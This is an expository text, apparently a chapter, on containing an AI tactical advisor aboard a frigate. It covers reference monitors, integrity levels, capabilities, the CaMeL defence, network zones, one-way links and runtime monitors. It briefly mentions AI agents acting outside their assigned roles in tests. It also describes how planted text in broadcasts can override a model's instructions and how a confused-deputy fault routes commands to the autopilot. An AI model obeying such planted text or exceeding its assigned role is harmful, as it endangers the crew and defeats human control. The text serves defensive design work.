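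### The reference monitor

Somebody has to build the component that does the checking. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported the work of a panel that the US Air Force had asked how people with different security clearances could safely share one computer. The panel proposed a reference monitor, which compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of authorised uses. It set three requirements for the mechanism:

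- Nobody can tamper with it.
- The system always invokes it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson illustrates the requirements with a Honeywell computer of the time. Its hardware kept each user's program within its own area of memory, which is a simple kind of reference monitor. But a program had to call the operating system to read or print anything, and the hardware check was off while most of the operating system ran, which broke the second requirement. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would have broken the third, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions.

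For the same reason, the frigate's combat management system is a poor place to check what the advisor may do, even though it already stands between many programs and the weapons. It is almost certainly much larger than the operating system that Anderson's panel rejected, and its makers change it often. A separate, much smaller component is easier to examine.

Anderson also lists what a reference monitor depends on but does not provide: correct identification of the requester, physical protection of the machines and their communications, and working hardware. If a program on the frigate can impersonate the operator's console, even a perfect monitor will approve its helm orders.

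### Less trusted data and more trusted data

A list of permissions covers one access at a time, so it can miss harm that arrives in several steps, when one program reads bad data and passes a result to the next. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) addressed this problem with rules that engineers call the Biba model, after its author, Kenneth Biba. Until then, military computer security had concentrated on secrecy. The paper's example of what this missed is a database of interstate transport routes. Secrecy rules give the database little protection because many unimportant programs may read it. But military logistics would depend on it in an emergency, so it needs strong protection against changes, though almost none against reading.

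The model gives every program and every piece of data an integrity level. One version, the low-water mark policy, has three rules:

- When a program reads something, its level becomes the lower of its own level and that of the data: new level = min(program's level, data's level).
- A program may change only data at or below its own level.
- A program may call on only those programs at or below its own level.

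Suppose the frigate sorts its data and commands into three levels of trust. Radio broadcasts from other ships, which are easy to falsify, are at level 1, radar tracks are at level 2, and rudder orders are at level 3. The advisor starts at level 2. Once it reads a ship-identification broadcast, it falls to level 1, and from then on it can change neither tracks nor rudder orders.

MITRE proves that no chain of programs can get around this. After a program reads something, its level is the same as that of what it read or lower, and it can write only at its own level or below. Information therefore never rises in level as it passes from one program to the next, so a false broadcast cannot reach the rudder however many programs handle it.

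MITRE admits that the policy has "rather disagreeable behavior". A program can lose access to things it needs just by reading the wrong item, and only restarting it restores that access. The better-known strict version fixes each program's level and forbids it to read anything lower. On the frigate, the advisor would then have to either ignore broadcasts or stay at level 1 permanently.

The operator's console is a harder problem for a warship. It displays the advisor's text, so it has read level 1 data, and under the rule it could no longer send a helm order. The practical answer is to use two separate programs, one that displays the advisor's output and one that takes helm orders, with only the officer passing information between them. MITRE's proof does not cover the officer, so the guarantee does not extend to a number she retypes from the screen.

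### The frigate's permission table

Anderson shows permissions as a grid, with a row for each program or user and a column for each thing they might use. The grid below shows the frigate's permissions this way. "Write" means the program's command takes effect directly. "Request" means the program may send a few fixed values to the governing computer, the main computer between the advisor and core ship systems, which decides whether to pass them on.

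| | Tracks | Chart display | Rudder orders | Engine orders | Weapon release | Software updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | Read; write in its own label field | Write on its own layer | Request | Request | None | None |
| Operator console | Read; set identities | Read and write | Write | Write | Write, with two people | None |
| Governing computer | Read | Write notices | Write | Write | None | None |
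| Maintenance account | Read recordings | Write in port | Write in port | Write in port | None | Write: advisor at sea, the rest in port |

Designers could reasonably dispute several of these cells, such as the advisor's right to request a rudder order, which a strict reading of least privilege would set to "none". The table allows the request because an officer who has to retype a course may enter 058 instead of 085, and a crew that finds retyping too slow may get a contractor to build an unreviewed shortcut. The advisor sends a course, a speed and a starting time, and the governing computer holds these until the officer accepts them. The request has no field for free text or another system's address. Engine orders have the same entry because a recommended manoeuvre includes a speed.

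The advisor's permission for weapon release is "none", so it may not even request it. The advisor can only display its engagement schedule, and the tactical officer enters any engagement herself. This slows the response when time is short, but letting a launch wait only for a keypress failed in the Patriot shootdowns, and an officer can't recall a missile the way she can reverse a turn. The governing computer's permission is also "none". It never receives weapon requests, so it doesn't need the permission, and withholding it ensures that a fault in that computer cannot fire a weapon.

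The console requires two people to release a weapon. Saltzer and Schroeder call this separation of privilege and give the example of a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people each give the correct command. Waiting for a second person may take too long when a frigate is firing its gun at fast boats, so a navy might accept one person for the gun and keep two for missiles. The combat management system can also fire under an engagement rule that the crew has switched on, so a full table would give that system its own row.

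Officers' helm and engine orders go straight from the console to the machinery, bypassing the governing computer, so that the bridge keeps normal steering if that computer crashes. As a result, no single set of checks covers every order, and the console becomes one of the most sensitive programs aboard. That sensitivity is another reason to keep the advisor's text out of the part of the console that sends orders.

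The software column matters most, because whoever can replace a program can change what it does with its permissions. In an example from Saltzer and Schroeder, an inspector wants to find out whether a user called O'Hara could ever read a file. The inspector has to check whether O'Hara has access now, then whether he can change the file's access settings, then whether he can change who may change them, and so on. On the frigate, an advisor that could update the governing computer's software could remove the check on its own rudder requests, so only the maintenance account may install software, and the governing computer may not update itself.

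Quick changes at sea are harder to rule out, because at least the French Navy wants them. The maintenance account may update the advisor at sea because the advisor's permissions are stored in the table, outside the advisor itself. A new version gets the same permissions as the old one, however different its code. If it needs another permission, the table must be changed, which can only be done in port and with a second person's approval.

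Machinery control itself must enforce the "in port" restriction by rejecting the maintenance account's commands at sea, perhaps through a key switch whose key the engineer officer holds. Otherwise, nothing at sea would stop a contractor who connects the engine data feed through that account, as in the earlier example. If the restriction exists only in a manual, the account can write at sea too, and the cell should read just "write".

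### Access lists and capabilities

Engineers can store a table like this by column, so that each piece of equipment keeps an access control list of those who may use it, or by row, so that each program holds a set of capabilities. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use the object it names. In one design they describe, the hardware marks each ticket with an extra bit, and ordinary instructions clear that bit whenever they write to memory, so a program can't forge a ticket by writing the right pattern of ones and zeros.

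Lists are easier to inspect and change than capabilities. An engineer can read the rudder controller's list to see who can move the rudder, and delete a name to stop one of them. Saltzer and Schroeder found that a file's owner who has given out a ticket cannot disable the copy, stop the holder from passing it on, or find all the copies without searching the whole system. They describe a partial remedy by the researcher Redell, in which the ticket leads to an intermediate object that the owner can destroy to cut off everyone who depends on it. On the frigate, the advisor's ticket for its chart layer could go through such an object, so that the tactical officer could remove the layer at once if it began to fill with errors.

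According to Saltzer and Schroeder, most real systems combined access control lists for people to manage with capabilities for speed while programs ran. The argument that capabilities are also needed for safety came later, from an accident with a billing file.

### The confused deputy

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates users' code, in a directory called SYSX. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file there about how people used the programming language, so the staff gave it permission to write files in SYSX.

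Users could ask the compiler for debugging information and name a file to receive it. Tymshare's billing records were also in SYSX, in a file called BILL. One user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the debugging output file. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. The operating system checked the compiler's licence, found it valid and allowed the write, and Tymshare lost its billing records.

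The user had no permission to write to BILL, and the operating system followed its rules. Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write output to any file in SYSX, but some users had good reason to put output there. It could refuse BILL by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and the compiler would need revising whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare added a way for the compiler to specify whether it was using its own licence or the user's. Some programs soon needed more than two such identities, and the conditions for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

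Hardy traces the fault to the compiler holding authority from two sources, its user and its licence, with no way to keep them apart. A file name identifies a file but does not show that the person who supplied the name may use it. A capability identifies the file and also shows that its holder may use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and each user would pass it a capability for the debugging file. A user who had no capability for BILL could not pass one, so the compiler would need no rule about BILL.

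### The same fault on the frigate

The frigate has a route planner that the shipyard installed years before the advisor. The navigator enters a passage plan, and the planner checks it against charted depths, then sends each new course to the autopilot. The planner has permission to write rudder orders so it can do this. The table above omits it because the people who drew up the table were thinking about the advisor.

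The advisor may not write rudder orders, but it needs to check whether a recommended turn would take the ship into shallow water, so the installers let it query the planner. Each query specifies the ship's position, the proposed course and where the planner should write the result, which is normally the advisor's chart layer.

One night in the strait, the advisor recommends turning 40 degrees to starboard and sends the route planner a request to check the depth. Because of a software fault, the request lists the autopilot's course input as the destination for the reply. The planner finds that the water is deep enough and sends the course to the autopilot. The autopilot accepts it because the route planner is on its list of permitted senders, and turns the ship towards the fishing boats. An inspector checking the records afterwards will find that every program stayed within its permissions.

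The repairs that failed in Hardy's case also fail here. The planner cannot stop sending output to the autopilot altogether, because the navigator relies on it to do so. If it stops only when the advisor makes the request, its programmers need a separate rule for each program that may query it, and they have to remember to write one whenever someone adds a program.

When the advisor sends the planner a question, it attaches a capability instead of naming a destination for the answer. A capability is a token that both identifies a destination and grants permission to write to it. The advisor may write answers only to its own chart layer, so it attaches the capability for that layer, and the planner writes the answer there. The planner has a separate capability for the autopilot, which it uses only for the navigator's plan. The advisor has no autopilot capability to attach, so neither a fault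 nor a planted message can make it send the answer to the autopilot.

The planner still holds both tickets while it answers, so a programmer could write code that uses the wrong one. This is a much smaller problem, because reviewers can find every place where the planner uses its autopilot ticket. The designers can remove it by running a second copy of the planner for the advisor's questions, with the same charts but no autopilot ticket. MITRE's third rule leads to the same design, because it forbids a less trusted program to call on a more trusted one. With two copies, someone has to keep both sets of charts up to date. If the second set is old, the advisor will recommend turns into water that is no longer deep enough.

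Hardy had a commercial interest in this argument because he worked for Key Logic, which developed an operating system based on capabilities. His report that such systems were smaller than their rivals and performed excellently is a developer's account of his own product. He also warned that adding capabilities to older mechanisms sometimes combined the disadvantages of both, and a warship full of older equipment would need capabilities added in this way. But the fault itself can occur in any system where a program with wide permissions accepts names from one with narrow permissions, and the governing computer will be in that position whenever it handles a request.

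### Why an instruction is not a permission

If the advisor is built on a large language model, its makers could begin its instructions with "Never issue helm orders." The model will probably comply nearly all the time, and the instruction may be worth having because it reduces the number of bad requests that other parts of the ship must refuse. But it does not give the same protection as an empty cell in the table, which means that the advisor has no connection to the autopilot and cannot turn the ship whatever text it produces. Once that connection exists, the ship's course depends on how strongly the instruction influences the model's output compared with everything else the model has read.

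The instruction fails all three of Anderson's requirements. It is open to tampering, because a sentence planted in an incoming message can work against it. It is not invoked at each action, because no separate step checks the model's output against the rule before the output takes effect. The mechanism that would have to apply it is the whole trained model, which nobody can analyse completely.

The frigate cannot solve this by cutting off the text, because the advisor is there partly to read message traffic, and even ship-identification broadcasts contain text that the sender fills in. Developers can train the model to ignore commands in such text, or they can add warnings to its instructions. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) argues that these defences give no formal guarantee and remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt to them. A navy has to expect such attackers, because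 an enemy who captures or copies an advisor can try different wordings against it for months.

A model can also act outside its assigned role even when nobody has tampered with its input, as some general AI agents have done in tests. Permissions enforced outside the model block unauthorized actions no matter how often or why the model attempts them.

### CaMeL: checking outside the model

If the check has to be outside the model, designers need a way to let the model do useful work with untrusted text. In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published a framework for this called CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning). It builds on an earlier design by Simon Willison that uses two language models. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, describes how the parts work together.

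The first model, called privileged, receives only the trusted user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. The second model, called quarantined, extracts values from the untrusted material but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, carries out the plan step by step and makes every call to an outside tool.

Suppose the tactical officer asks for a course that avoids the mined area reported in the latest message. The privileged model, which never sees the message, writes a plan with four steps: open the message, extract the coordinates of the area, ask the route planner for a course around it, and draw the result on the chart. The quarantined model then reads the message. If an enemy has inserted an order to turn north at once, that order cannot add a fifth step, because the plan is already written and only the interpreter can carry it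 out.

Willison's two models protect the sequence of steps, but an attacker can still change the values those steps use, such as the coordinates. CaMeL therefore tags each value with its source and permitted readers, and the interpreter checks the tags against a policy before each tool call. On the frigate, the policy could let coordinates from a radio message go to the chart but not into a rudder request.

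These tags provide some of the same protection as MITRE's integrity levels without the worst side effect. Under the low-water mark policy, reading one broadcast lowers the level of the whole program. In CaMeL, the mark applies to the value from the broadcast and whatever the interpreter computes from it, so the program can still use its higher-integrity data for other purposes.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for AI agents that use tools, while completing tasks at a similar rate to undefended agents. CaMeL does still seem to make agents somewhat less useful, since *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that this loss will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. The AgentDojo tasks are office work such as handling email and payments, where a slow or failed task is an annoyance. No public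 test covers tactical advice, where the same delay could matter much more.

CaMeL also leaves several problems for a ship's designers. If the coordinates in the message are false, the chart will show a minefield in the wrong place, and the officer may steer around it into real danger. The tag at least lets the display mark the area as unconfirmed. Somebody also has to write the policies, and a policy that is too permissive will allow bad requests. The interpreter becomes the reference monitor, so it has to meet Anderson's requirements.

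CaMeL is hardest to apply to the frigate's advisor because it starts from a trusted person's request, while the advisor watches the sea all night and has to decide for itself when something needs attention. Its makers could give it a fixed set of plans that officers approve in advance, such as one for fast boats and another for an unidentified aircraft. That would keep incoming text from shaping the steps, but the advisor would have no plan for a situation nobody foresaw, which is when a crew would most want advice.

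Two papers from 2026 extend this approach in ways that matter for a ship. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, so that software can verify a plan before it runs. A suitable rule for the frigate would be that no rudder request reaches the autopilot until an officer has accepted it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* applies CaMeL to systems in which several AI agents exchange messages. In its example, planted text reaches both a database agent and the agent that coordinates the work, and CaMeL treats the text as untrusted data in both. A ship with separate agents for tactics, power and maintenance would need the same protection. Without it, the tactical advisor could pass on a false broadcast that looks to the power agent like a request from the advisor itself.

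## Separate subsystems: network zones, one-way links and partitioned computers

A permission table works only if the software enforcing it does. If a single network connects the advisor to everything else aboard, one wrong setting can give it access to the rudder controls. Separation means dividing the ship's computers into groups, so that a program in one group can affect other groups only through connections the designers chose.

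The strongest form of separation puts the advisor on its own computer with no link to the rest of the ship. An officer reads its screen, then turns to another console and types. *vCDS*, by Daughety, Pendleton and colleagues, describes this arrangement, known as a "swivel-chair setup", on military computers that handle different levels of secrecy. Staff often carry files between those machines on removable devices. Carrying files by hand would not work on the frigate, because the advisor needs radar tracks that change every second.

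A weaker form of separation gives the advisor its own computer and network, and joins them to the other networks through a controlled link. The link may be a firewall, which passes or blocks messages according to a list of rules, or a connection that carries data in only one direction. The weakest form runs the advisor and other programs on one computer and relies on software to keep them apart. It saves space and cable, and may be the only choice on a ship with a single digital core. This ranking assumes that each form is built with equal care, because a carelessly built firewall between two machines can let through more than a good partition inside one.

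### Zones and conduits on merchant ships

Engineers call a group of systems under one security policy a zone, and a controlled link between two zones a conduit. The most detailed public rule that applies these ideas to ships is UR E26, *Cyber resilience of ships* (2023), from IACS. IACS is the association of classification societies, which set technical standards for merchant ships and inspect them. The rule is mandatory for passenger ships and larger cargo ships on international voyages if their owners signed the building contract on or after 1 July 2024. It is optional guidance for warships.

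IACS applies the rule to propulsion, steering, electrical power, firefighting, flooding detection, navigation and communications, among other systems. Its main requirements for separating them are:

- Only traffic that the designers have explicitly allowed may cross a zone's boundary.
- Systems that provide required safety functions need zones of their own on physically separate networks, which share no components with other networks.
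- Navigation and communications may not share a zone with machinery.
- The crew must be able to isolate a zone without stopping the systems in it from doing their main job.
- Systems outside the rule's scope count as untrusted and need physically separate networks, unless they meet the same requirements as the zone they join.

A navy that applied the last requirement literally to a frigate would treat the ship's own combat system as an untrusted network, because weapons are not on IACS's list. An advisor running in the combat system would still share a zone with the launchers, so the navy would have to give the advisor its own zone.

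IACS accepts very different devices as boundaries. One is a dry contact, an electrical switch that opens or closes to signal a single fact, such as whether a generator is running. It cannot carry a helm order, whatever the advisor does. IACS also accepts a firewall, although a firewall can carry anything its rules allow and an administrator can change those rules. A captain therefore can't tell from a certificate of compliance how strong a particular boundary is.

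The paperwork is more informative, because the shipyard or other systems integrator must submit a diagram of every zone and conduit and describe each conduit's purpose, protocols, data flows and permitted traffic. Before delivery, it must also show that the boundaries pass only the permitted traffic, for example by checking the firewall rules or scanning for open network ports that should be closed. A port scan might still miss the contractor's mistake on the frigate, where the engine data feed uses a maintenance account that can also change settings. Industrial equipment often handles readings and commands through the same port, so the inspector would also have to check which commands the account can send.

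The owner must keep the diagram up to date, which would be a burden on a ship that adapts its decision aids within days, as the French Navy wants to do. Designers can reduce this burden by confining quick changes to software inside the advisor's zone and leaving the conduits unchanged.

IACS wrote the rule to protect against attacks, and its definition of a cyber incident excludes system failures. The boundaries still help with failures, because a closed route blocks faulty messages as well as hostile ones.

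### Enclaves on American warships

The US Navy calls its zones enclaves. In 2015 it was preparing CYBERSAFE, a programme that reserves the strictest security requirements for a small set of critical components. According to Breaking Defense (2015), Navy briefing slides put systems for safely manoeuvring and controlling the ship in the first of four critical areas, and systems for self-defence, sensors and weapons in the second.

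A year later, three of the programme's directors, Elliott, Vyas and Lazarski (2016), wrote in *From Subs to Cyber* that the Navy would place new control points between enclaves such as weapons, machinery and C4I (command, control, communications, computers and intelligence). It would also grade every system as mission critical, mission essential or neither, and apply security controls to match. They modelled the programme on SUBSAFE, the quality-assurance scheme for American submarines. The head of the Navy's ship-systems command later told reporters that it was also working on "disconnect procedures" for use in battle if an enclave failed to protect a system (Defense Daily, *NAVSEA pushing cybersecurity on ships*). The U.S. Navy (2023) has since made CYBERSAFE part of its general cybersecurity programme.

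A tactical advisor fits awkwardly into these enclaves because it reads from machinery, weapons and C4I but would probably run in either the weapons or the C4I enclave. If it runs in the weapons enclave, it is on the same side of the control point as the launchers. The public descriptions of these enclaves predate such advisors and concentrate on attackers from outside the ship.

The Navy's current programme is SABER (Situational Awareness, Boundary Enforcement and Response). It monitors machinery, navigation and combat systems for signs of a cyberattack, then alerts the crew and offers possible responses. Navy SBIR, the Navy's small-business research programme, describes SABER as a boundary defence system integrated within different enclaves. Johns Hopkins APL, a university laboratory that developed parts of SABER, reports that the Navy is combining several earlier efforts into one programme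 for all its surface ships. One of those efforts defended the Ship Self-Defense System, one of the two combat systems that Rebellion's Iris is meant to work with.

In April 2026 the Navy issued a market research notice, NAVSEA's *Situational Awareness, Boundary Enforcement and Response (SABER) Computing Hardware for Surface Ships* (2026), asking companies about supplying up to 60 sets of equipment for the programme over five years, for production after 2027. The list includes "boundary defense" units that double as packet collectors, which suggests that they record network traffic as well as guard it. The notice did not commit the Navy to a purchase.

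Public sources don't establish whether SABER can block a message by itself or only report it. If it can only report, it is a poor defence against an advisor with a path to the autopilot, because the ship would begin to turn before a sailor had read the alert. SABER might not raise an alert at all, because a course that the route planner sends on the advisor's behalf, as in the confused deputy example, looks like any other course from the planner.

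Control points can also block traffic that the ship needs. *Zero Trust at Sea*, by Croteau, Landis and Srinivasan of the US Naval Academy, examines this risk for networks that check every request, wherever it comes from. Such networks ashore often rely on a central server to approve access. A ship can lose its satellite link to that server, and battle damage can cut its internal network in two. The paper proposes that navigation, engineering and combat systems each decide locally who gets access, so that each can carry on alone. The framework is a proposal, but the principle is sound for the frigate. If damage cuts the advisor's conduits, the ship should lose only the advisor's advice.

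### Guidance on AI and operational technology

UR E26 and the American programmes concern computers in general. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) addresses AI specifically. Nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), the National Security Agency and the Australian Signals Directorate, wrote it as voluntary guidance for operators of critical infrastructure such as power and water plants.

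The agencies recommend pushing data from operational technology to the AI, without giving the AI lasting access to that technology. On the frigate, a pull design would have the advisor log in to machinery control to read the available engine power. Machinery control would need an account for the advisor, and a contractor could give that account too many rights. In a push design, machinery control sends the figure every second and accepts no logins from the advisor, so it needs no account that could be misconfigured.

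They also advise operators to limit how far an AI can actively control equipment without a human in the loop, partly because problems can grow before anyone notices them. Operators should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control if the AI fails. The logs should identify the AI separately from other machines and users, which would help an investigator on the frigate find out whether an unexpected course came from the advisor or the navigator.

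The agencies' firmest warning is that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. Their concern includes false information that such a model gives to the people who decide. A narrow reading of the warning would allow an advisor built on a language model, because the officer makes the decision, but it would give the crew little protection when the officer has no time to check the advice.

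The guidance is expert advice and includes no test results. Its advice on data flow applies well to a ship, where engines and generators run on similar equipment. The advice on human control is harder to apply, because a ship's crew may have to react to a missile faster than water plant operators usually have to act.

### How a one-way link works

A push design still uses an ordinary two-way network connection. Even when machinery control only sends data, the advisor's server returns acknowledgements, and a flaw in the software that handles them could let other data in. CISA recommends one-way transfer into an audited holding area for data that has to leave operational technology for business networks.

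A one-way link, or data diode, physically removes the return path. A common design uses a single optical fibre, with only a light source on the machinery side's circuit board and only a detector on the advisor's. Software on the advisor's side therefore cannot send anything back along the fibre. No password or software update can change this, but a technician could create a return path by connecting a second cable.

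On an ordinary connection, the receiver confirms what has arrived and the sender repeats the rest. Across a one-way link, the sender gets no confirmation, so it numbers its messages and may send each one several times. The receiver can detect a gap in the numbers but cannot request the missing message. This hardly matters for engine power, because a new figure follows a second later, but it matters more for a one-off report from headquarters. The advisor's display should also show the age of each reading, because a broken link would otherwise look the same as a steady engine.

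A one-way link ensures that data flows in only one direction, but it does not check whether the data is accurate. If a falsified ship-identification broadcast crosses the link, the advisor will use it to rank threats. The link also does not protect machinery from bad data that enters on the machinery side, as happened when the American cruiser Yorktown lost propulsion in 1997.

Navies may already have one-way links that were installed to protect secrecy. Daughety and colleagues describe diodes that let data pass only from a less secret system to a more secret one. Their own design protects secrecy and treats integrity as a separate matter. The frigate needs to protect the integrity of its core ship systems, so data should flow from the more trusted system to the less trusted one. Both rules allow engine data to flow from machinery control to the advisor, because machinery control is probably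 less secret than the advisor and certainly more trusted. The rules conflict when the more secret of two systems is also the more trusted one. A diode installed for secrecy between the advisor and a less secret autopilot would send data to the advisor, as integrity requires, but one between an unclassified advisor and a secret launch system would send the advisor's output to the launchers, which integrity forbids.

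Advice also has to get from the advisor to the crew. A second one-way link back to machinery control would defeat the purpose, since two diodes in opposite directions make a two-way connection. The frigate's designers therefore send the advice somewhere else:

| From | To | What crosses | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery control | Advisor | Available engine power, generator status | One-way |
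| Navigation | Advisor | Position, heading, speed | One-way |
| Combat management system | Advisor | Radar tracks, remaining ammunition | One-way |
| Communications | Advisor | Ship-identification broadcasts, message traffic | One-way |
| Advisor | Display | Threat ranking, recommended manoeuvre, engagement schedule | One-way |
| Advisor | Governing computer | Requested course, speed and starting time | Controlled, fixed fields only |

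This layout requires two changes to the earlier design. The permission table let the advisor write labels into the track database, but the one-way link from the combat management system now prevents this. The labels move to the display, where the crew can see them but engagement rules can't read them. The advisor's copy of the route planner moves into the advisor's zone, with its own charts.

### The cost of retyping

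No link in the table carries an engagement from the advisor to the weapons, so the tactical officer has to enter it by hand. Suppose radar first detects a missile 25 kilometres away, flying just above the waves at 300 metres per second. It will reach the ship in about 83 seconds. If the officer takes ten seconds to retype the advisor's proposal, the missile gets three kilometres closer.

Much of the 83 seconds is not available for deciding, so ten seconds matters more than it may seem. If the frigate's own missile averages 900 metres per second and must hit the attacker at least five kilometres away, the attacker covers a third of that distance while the missile flies out. The frigate therefore has to launch by the time the attacker is at 5 × (1 + 300/900), or about 6.7 kilometres, which is 61 seconds after detection.

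A captain will also want time for a second shot in case the first one misses. If the crew needs five seconds to see the result of the first shot, the frigate has to fire that shot within 47 seconds of detection. Retyping for ten seconds before each shot would leave only about 24 seconds to identify the missile and decide. If the officer enters the second engagement while the first shot is still in flight, that rises to about 37 seconds.

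Better consoles would reduce the delay further without any link from the advisor. The combat management system already holds the track, so the officer can select the contact and a weapon on the console instead of typing numbers. If that takes three seconds, the attacker covers 900 metres. The advisor's screen only has to show the same track number as the console so that the officer can find the contact quickly.

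The delay from retyping matters much less against the two slow boats in the strait, so a link that carries recommended courses is useful there more for avoiding typing errors than for saving time. In missile defence the time saved is valuable, but a link from the advisor to the launchers would also be the fastest way for a wrong identification to cause a launch.

### Several partitions on one computer

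Separate servers and cables suit the imagined frigate, which has room for them. A ship built around one digital core would need to separate programs that share a computer, and a small console might too. On the frigate's bridge console, for example, the program that shows the advisor's text has to stay separate from the one that takes helm orders.

A separation kernel is a small operating-system core that divides one computer into isolated partitions. When the computer starts, the kernel reads a fixed list of partitions and the channels between them, and gives each partition its own memory, devices and share of processor time. While a program runs, the processor checks every memory address the program uses against a table for its partition, which only the kernel can change, and blocks access to memory outside the partition. When the program's time is up, the kernel pauses it and runs the next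 one, so a program stuck in a loop cannot stop the others. Programs in different partitions can exchange data only through the listed channels, such as memory that one partition may write and another may only read.

This comes closer to Anderson's three requirements than an ordinary operating system does. The hardware checks every memory access, and the kernel is small enough to analyse thoroughly. The best-known example, seL4, has a mathematical proof that its code meets its specification. It also controls access through capabilities, so a partition cannot use a channel without holding a capability for it.

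Some devices, such as network cards and graphics processors, can read and write memory directly, bypassing the main processor's check, unless separate hardware restricts them. Large language models normally run on graphics processors, so a navy that wanted to run such an advisor in a partition would have to restrict those too. Giving the advisor its own server avoids this problem.

The closest public analogue to a contained advisor comes from aircraft. Collins Aerospace makes RapidEdge, software that lets several drones carry out a mission together with little human help. An operator sets the goal, and RapidEdge plans the mission and sends airspeed, bank and vertical-speed commands to each drone's autopilot. Cofer (2025) reports in *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* that the company ran RapidEdge unmodified on seL4, inside a virtual machine (a software imitation of a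 whole computer) running Linux. RapidEdge had one interface to the outside. It completed a simulated surveillance mission with several drones, and their flight behaviour matched that in an earlier flight demonstration.

The result matters for ships because mission software is large and changes often, and nobody wants to rewrite it for each new security measure. A navy could in principle run an existing advisor in a similar isolated environment and replace the advisor as often as needed without changing that environment. Collins plans a separate virtual machine for quickly adding new functions, which is close to what the French Navy wants for its decision aids.

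The demonstration was limited. It ran on a development board connected to a simulator, and no aircraft flew. Support for multiple processor cores was unfinished, so only one virtual machine ran on seL4, and two other RapidEdge applications ran elsewhere in the simulation. Cofer, who works for the company that makes the software, reports that it worked inside the virtual machine but does not describe any attempt to break out. Other teams have made such attempts on aircraft running seL4.

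RapidEdge also differs from a tactical advisor in that it issues steering commands. The kernel ensures that these commands leave only through the permitted interface, but it does not check whether they are safe, so a dangerous bank angle can still reach the autopilot. Cofer lists a firewall, a security guard for messages and a behaviour monitor among the planned additions.

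## A main computer that checks the advisor's requests

On the imagined frigate, the governing computer checks whether a requested turn is safe. Such a computer can act as a gatekeeper, a limiter or an arbiter. These roles protect against different things, and a ship may not need all of them.

### Gatekeeper, limiter and arbiter

Suppose the frigate is heading 045 at 12 metres per second, about 23 knots, when the two small craft appear to port. The advisor requests course 085 at the same speed, starting immediately.

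A gatekeeper approves or refuses the request before it is carried out. It checks that 085 is a valid course, that the chart shows deep water in that direction and that the officer of the watch has accepted the turn. If all three are true, it sends the course to the autopilot. If a current later pushes the ship towards a shoal, the gatekeeper will not react, because there is no new request to check.

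A limiter monitors the ship instead of checking the request. It lets the turn begin, then keeps comparing the ship's position and speed with set bounds, such as a minimum distance from shoal water. If the ship reaches a bound, the limiter overrides the autopilot's course and turns it away, whether that course came from the advisor or from the navigator's passage plan.

An arbiter chooses between conflicting orders. For example, the advisor may request a course of 085 while the passage plan specifies 045 and a collision-avoidance program orders the ship to slow to 5 metres per second. If the arbiter ranks collision avoidance first, the passage plan second and the advisor last, the ship slows down and stays on 045. The ranking needs care because two sensible orders can combine badly. The collision-avoidance program calculated its speed for a ship on 045, so if the arbiter combined that speed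 with the advisor's course, the frigate would make a slow turn that neither program had checked.

So far the frigate's governing computer is only a gatekeeper. Adding a limiter would protect the ship after the officer has accepted a request, but the limiter would need its own safe action to take when it intervenes. Engineers have worked on this problem for decades, mostly for aircraft and factories.

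### Runtime assurance and the Simplex architecture

Runtime assurance lets an untrusted controller act while a simpler, trusted one monitors it and takes over at set limits. An early and influential version is the Simplex architecture. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presented it as a way to change the software of factories and weapon systems while they run. The usual safeguard was to run copies of a program on several computers and use the majority's output, which makes upgrades awkward. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the old copies outvote the new ones. If they upgrade the majority and the new version has a bug, the whole system fails. A navy that wants to update its advisor every few days has the same problem.

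Simplex has four parts:

- An untrusted controller, which performs well but is too complex to verify. On the frigate, this is the advisor.
- A trusted fallback, which performs less well but which engineers have verified. On the frigate, it could be a short program that turns the ship away from shoal water.
- A monitor, which tracks the state of the ship.
- A switching rule, which decides whose order reaches the rudder.

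The switching rule rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts every other command without checking whether it is the best one. Sha explains in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* that it is often impossible to tell whether a complex controller's command is correct, but possible to tell whether the machine would remain recoverable after carrying it out.

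Sha illustrates the idea with sorting a list. Suppose a programmer has a fast sorting program that can't be verified and a slow one that has been. The fast program runs first and is only allowed to rearrange the items, not add, delete or change them. A small checker then goes through the result once to see whether it is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is therefore always correct, no matter how badly the fast program performs.

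He gives the Boeing 777 as an example from service. Its normal flight controller is new and complex, while its simpler secondary controller uses control laws from the 747, which had been flying for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions that the secondary controller can handle, so that the secondary controller can take over at any time.

Sha says that for this to work, engineers must verify that faults in the untrusted program cannot corrupt the fallback, that the fallback always runs in time, and that it works correctly despite every fault the designers have assumed. On the frigate, separate servers help with the first requirement. To verify the other two, engineers must test the fallback with the steering gear it will use.

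### How far from shoal water the monitor must act

Suppose the frigate is heading straight for a shoal at 12 metres per second. Ten seconds pass between the monitor's decision and the start of the turn, because the computers have to switch over and the steering gear has to move the rudder. The ship then covers another 600 metres towards the shoal before she has turned away. The distance at which the monitor must act is

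speed × delay + turning distance + margin.

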